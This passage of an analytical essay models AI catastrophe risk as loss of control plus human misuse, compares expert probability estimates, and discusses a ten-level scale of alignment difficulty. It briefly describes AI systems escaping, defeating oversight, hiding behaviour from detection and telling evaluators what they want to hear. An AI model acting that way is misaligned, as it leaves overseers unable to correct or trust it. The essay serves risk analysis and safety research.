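| Total if h halves | 0.22 | 0.145 |
| Total if u falls to zero and h stays the same | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If researchers found a method that halved u, Ada's total would fall by about 40% and Ben's by only 8%. Even a complete solution to the control problem would leave five-sixths of Ben's total. Ada and Ben think a catastrophe is equally likely, but most of the difficulty Ben sees is political.

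Ada and Ben disagree much less about the value of one percentage point. Lowering u by one point lowers the total by 1 − h points, which is 0.95 for Ada and 0.80 for Ben. Halving u matters more to Ada because it removes ten points of her risk and two and a half of Ben's. The ranking therefore matters most for work that removes a fixed share of a danger, such as a safeguard that would stop half of all escapes.

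### When solving alignment would make matters worse

Better control could also raise h, since a more obedient system is more useful to someone planning to seize power. If perfect control reduces Ada's u to zero but raises her h from 0.05 to 0.15, her total falls from 0.24 to 0.15. This reduction is less than half of what it would be if h stayed at 0.05.

Once u is zero, the total equals the new h, so solving alignment makes matters worse only if the new h is higher than the old total, which is 0.24 for both Ada and Ben. Ada's h would have to rise almost fivefold to reach 0.24, while Ben's would have to rise by only a fifth. Even if they agreed completely about how obedient AI helps plotters, only Ben would have much reason to think that alignment research might backfire.

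In Ada's estimate, partial success is riskier than complete success. If a new method only halves her u but still raises h to 0.15, her total is 0.235, almost the same as before. This could happen if developers learn to make AI follow instructions long before they learn to stop it from escaping. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument supports the direction of the change in h but not its size, so 0.15 is only an illustration.

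### What the model leaves out

The model separates uncontrolled machines from harmful people, but people can cause a loss of control by releasing a dangerous system on purpose or skipping a safety method that works. If 0.08 of Ada's 0.20 comes from such people, a perfect technical method would leave u at 0.08, because they would not use it. Her total would then be about 0.13 instead of 0.05. Laws and limits on access would have to deal with the remaining risk.

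Some causes raise both risks. Racing between companies or countries is the clearest example, because it shortens testing and puts powerful AI into more hands. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports Hinton's view, expressed in April 2025, that a profit-driven approach makes both an AI takeover and misuse by bad actors more likely. If an agreement to slow down cut both u and h by a quarter, Ada's and Ben's totals would both fall from 0.24 to about 0.18, so they would have equal reason to support it. Changing only u in the model misses this kind of remedy.

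The model also counts only catastrophes. It leaves out deepfakes, fraud and unemployment, although false information was the most common concern among researchers in the AI Impacts survey. A person may rank misuse first because of such harms and still give h a very low value.

Finally, the model treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If Ada and Ben both thought a catastrophe caused by people would be half as bad as a loss of control, perhaps because humanity could recover from it more easily, they should halve (1 − u) × h. Ada's weighted total would then be 0.22 and Ben's 0.145. If they instead thought a lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction, Ben's situation would look worse than Ada's.

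### What the published probabilities cover

Newspapers often print different experts' probabilities side by side as if they were estimates of the same event, but some correspond to u, some to R, and some to neither.

Hinton has given two figures that are easy to confuse. In the April 2025 interview that Nolan describes, he put the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10% to 20%, without setting a time limit. That estimate covered machines taking control, not people misusing them. In September 2026, International Business Times reports, he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, and the later figure covers a shorter period, so it does not show that his estimate of the risk fell. If his 2025 range still held, extinction within ten years would make up at least half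 of the total takeover risk, so he may have become more pessimistic. He may also never have meant the numbers to fit together, since he called the earlier one a "wild guess" and said of the later one that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Grey and Segerie list 20% for Bengio, a figure usually reported as his view in 2023, beside Hinton's 10% to 20% and estimates from nine other people, ranging from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. They warn that the definition of "doom" varies between existential catastrophe, human extinction and permanent disempowerment, and they do not say which one Bengio meant or over what period. Bengio's 2023 questionnaire combined misuse and misalignment into one probability of catastrophe. If he reached 20% by the same reasoning, it corresponds to R and covers more than Hinton's figure. In that case, a reader who takes both numbers as estimates of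 the risk from rogue AI would overstate Bengio's fear of it.

The 5% median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was for extinction, or equally lasting and severe disempowerment "of the human species", from AI advances in general. This is closer to R than to u, since an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count. A dictatorship probably would not, because some humans would still hold power, so the figure may leave out much of what worries people about concentrated power. The 10% median that Grace and colleagues report for human inability to control AI corresponds to u, but it is higher than the 5% figure, and in the model u can never be larger than R.

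AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats 5% as a minimum, because a version of the question limited to the next hundred years also had a median of 5%, and the probability over all time should be at least as high. AI Impacts considers the result robust because four similar questions had medians of 5% or 10%. This agreement is good evidence that the number didn't come from one odd wording, but it may also mean that respondents paid little attention to the wording and wrote down a small round number whether or not the question had a time limit.

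The median has since risen. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Respondents disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

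The order of concerns stayed much the same while the median probability doubled. Portfolio reports that between 69% and 72% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each of three dangers: dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, authoritarian control, and growing inequality. Only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. So a group can become more worried about extinction while still expressing more concern about misuse, and its median probability does not show which danger concerns it most.

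The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25%, with half of the answers between 14% and 50%, but for a different event. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" without mentioning AI, so the answers include nuclear war and natural pandemics as well as AI. One respondent said most of their estimate came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others disagreed about the meaning of disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence.

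| Estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Closest match in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, April 2025: 10–20% | AI systems take control | None | u |
| Hinton, September 2026: 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Part of u |
| Bengio, as listed by Grey and Segerie: 20% | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear, perhaps R |
| AI Impacts, 2023 median: 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment because of AI advances | None | R, probably without human takeovers |
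| AI Impacts, 2023 median: 10% | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | u |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 median: 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment because of AI advances | None | R, probably without human takeovers |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 median: 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | R plus dangers unrelated to AI |

Different time limits alone can reverse a comparison between two risk estimates. Hinton's 10% within a decade looks much smaller than the safety leaders' 25% before 2100, but a constant 10% risk per decade would give a total risk of about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.33). If the danger is instead concentrated in the first few years after superintelligence arrives, and those years fall within the decade, the risk by 2100 might be only slightly higher than 10%. Converting one figure into the other requires a separate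 forecast of when the danger will come.

Estimates also depend on the policies that people expect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects such warnings mainly with an unintended loss of control. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without naming a period. Because Williams's figure is conditional, his estimate for the world he actually expects could be much lower.

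Some comparisons put the estimated risk of one catastrophe beside that of a much smaller one. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Hinton's 10% and then a 10% figure from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study with 272 experts, in which a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. NDTV also describes the study's figure as the risk if nobody introduces more safeguards, but the experts estimated about 17% to 21% for the leading dangers without further measures, and about 10% with mitigations.

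Survey answers depend on who is asked as well as on the wording. A survey at a Harvard event used AI Impacts' question on extinction and disempowerment, with a few changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range before the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

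*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that researchers study narrower probabilities instead of asking only for the chance of extinction. These include the chances of detecting a given dangerous behaviour in time, stopping it once detected, and recovering from a given disruption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous behaviour has a probability of 0.5, timely detection 0.8, successful intervention 0.9 and recovery 0.5. Then u is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.07. Better monitoring that raised detection to 0.9 would lower u to about 0.05. Researchers can measure detection in experiments, though a system that hides its behaviour may be harder to catch than the ones they test. The same steps apply to a human attacker, so this method would also show which safeguards reduce both u and h.

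### The scale of alignment difficulty

Technical difficulty is only one of the things that determine u, and none of these probabilities measures it. Sammy Martin, a writer on AI safety, proposed a separate scale for it in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. He expanded an idea from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had placed possible futures on a spectrum from very easy to impossible alignment. Each level of Martin's scale corresponds to the least sophisticated technique that would align a transformative AI, meaning one powerful enough to change the world profoundly.

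| Level | What would be enough | What could still go wrong, or makes the level hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals | Misuse, or reckless choices of training goal |
| 2–3 | Feedback from people, with AI feedback added at level 3 | Systems pursue crude substitutes for what people want |
| 4–6 | Oversight beyond unaided human judgement, with help from AI researchers or tools that inspect a model's internal processes | Systems learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear |
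| 7 | Risky experiments on systems that people can still contain | Systems routinely defeat oversight |
| 8–9 | New theory worked out in advance, or a replacement for deep learning | Systems suddenly become so capable that earlier methods fail |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin ordered the levels by his own judgement and does not claim that the steps between them are equal. He guessed the largest jumps come between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. When GPT-4 was among the leading models, he thought such models needed techniques from level 2 or 3 and that developers were already using them. A later model might need techniques from level 5, so he described alignment as an effort to keep the available techniques ahead of what the newest systems require.

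Martin used the scale to argue that misuse is a relatively bigger problem if alignment is easier. Easier alignment lowers the risk of misalignment, but not the risk that people will misuse an *aligned* transformative AI. In the model, this means holding h constant and lowering u. With h at 0.05 and u at 0.20, people cause about 17% of the total risk. If u is 0.05, they cause about 49%, and if u is 0.01, about 83%. Across these cases, the chance of a catastrophe caused by people rises only from 4% to 5%.

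The argument depends on h staying constant. Martin assumes that transformative AI will be built and asks what happens once it is aligned, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether progress in alignment techniques makes misuse easier. If it does, misuse becomes more important in absolute as well as relative terms.

Few people know which level is right, so a single value of u may be an average of very different possibilities. Suppose Ada thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, with u at 0.01, and that it is hard, with u at 0.39. Her average is still 0.20 and her total still 0.24. But people cause 83% of the remaining risk if alignment is easy and about 7% if it is hard. She ranks loss of control first overall, but would reverse the ranking if she learned that alignment was easy.

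Martin drew practical conclusions from this uncertainty. In an easy scenario, he would move resources towards misuse, the economy and geopolitics. In a very hard one, he would test the leading systems thoroughly, to show how bad the situation was and build support for stopping. A strategy that is necessary in an easy scenario could cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. For example, a democracy that hurried to build superintelligence before a hostile state might protect itself if alignment were easy, but would cause a loss of control if it were hard.

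### Which kind of difficulty the ranking changes

A risk ranking can change an estimate of overall difficulty only if it adds a danger or changes the size of one. Ada and Ben rank the dangers in opposite orders but arrive at the same total. Someone who counted only Ada's estimate for loss of control would start at 0.20. Adding Ada's h would raise the total to 0.24, and adding Ben's instead would raise it to 0.36. Scientists who add misuse to an unchanged estimate for loss of control should therefore be more pessimistic overall than people who count only loss of control. Those who move probability from u to h while keeping the same total face an equally difficult problem, but more of it involves politics, policing and institutions.

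The ranking does not change technical difficulty, because a system is no easier to align when the people around it are more dangerous. Martin noted that his scale measures the difficulty of technical alignment, not the difficulty of keeping humanity safe. A value of u also does not determine a level on the scale. Two researchers might both place alignment at level 7, but one might put u at 0.05 because she expects governments to ban the dangerous systems, and the other at 0.50 because he expects a race.

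The ranking of these risks can still affect how much alignment is enough. On one of Martin's interpretations, a technique works well enough if it can align a system that can reduce the risk from other AI, for instance by greatly improving cyber defence or doing alignment research. He cites Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and others who think that aligning an AI capable of automating alignment research would be enough. Someone who expects hostile people to have powerful AI may need a more capable system than that to defend against them, and Martin thinks more sophisticated systems are plausibly harder to align.

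How capable the defender must be depends on whether new technology favours attackers. In the discussion of *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to the scale, one participant called the balance between attack and defence perhaps the most important factor, and extremely difficult to predict. They added that a strong advantage for attackers could push people towards more aggressive strategies. Ben, who worries about attackers with obedient AI, might therefore need researchers to reach a higher level of the scale than Ada does, even if the two agree about how hard it is to align any particular system.
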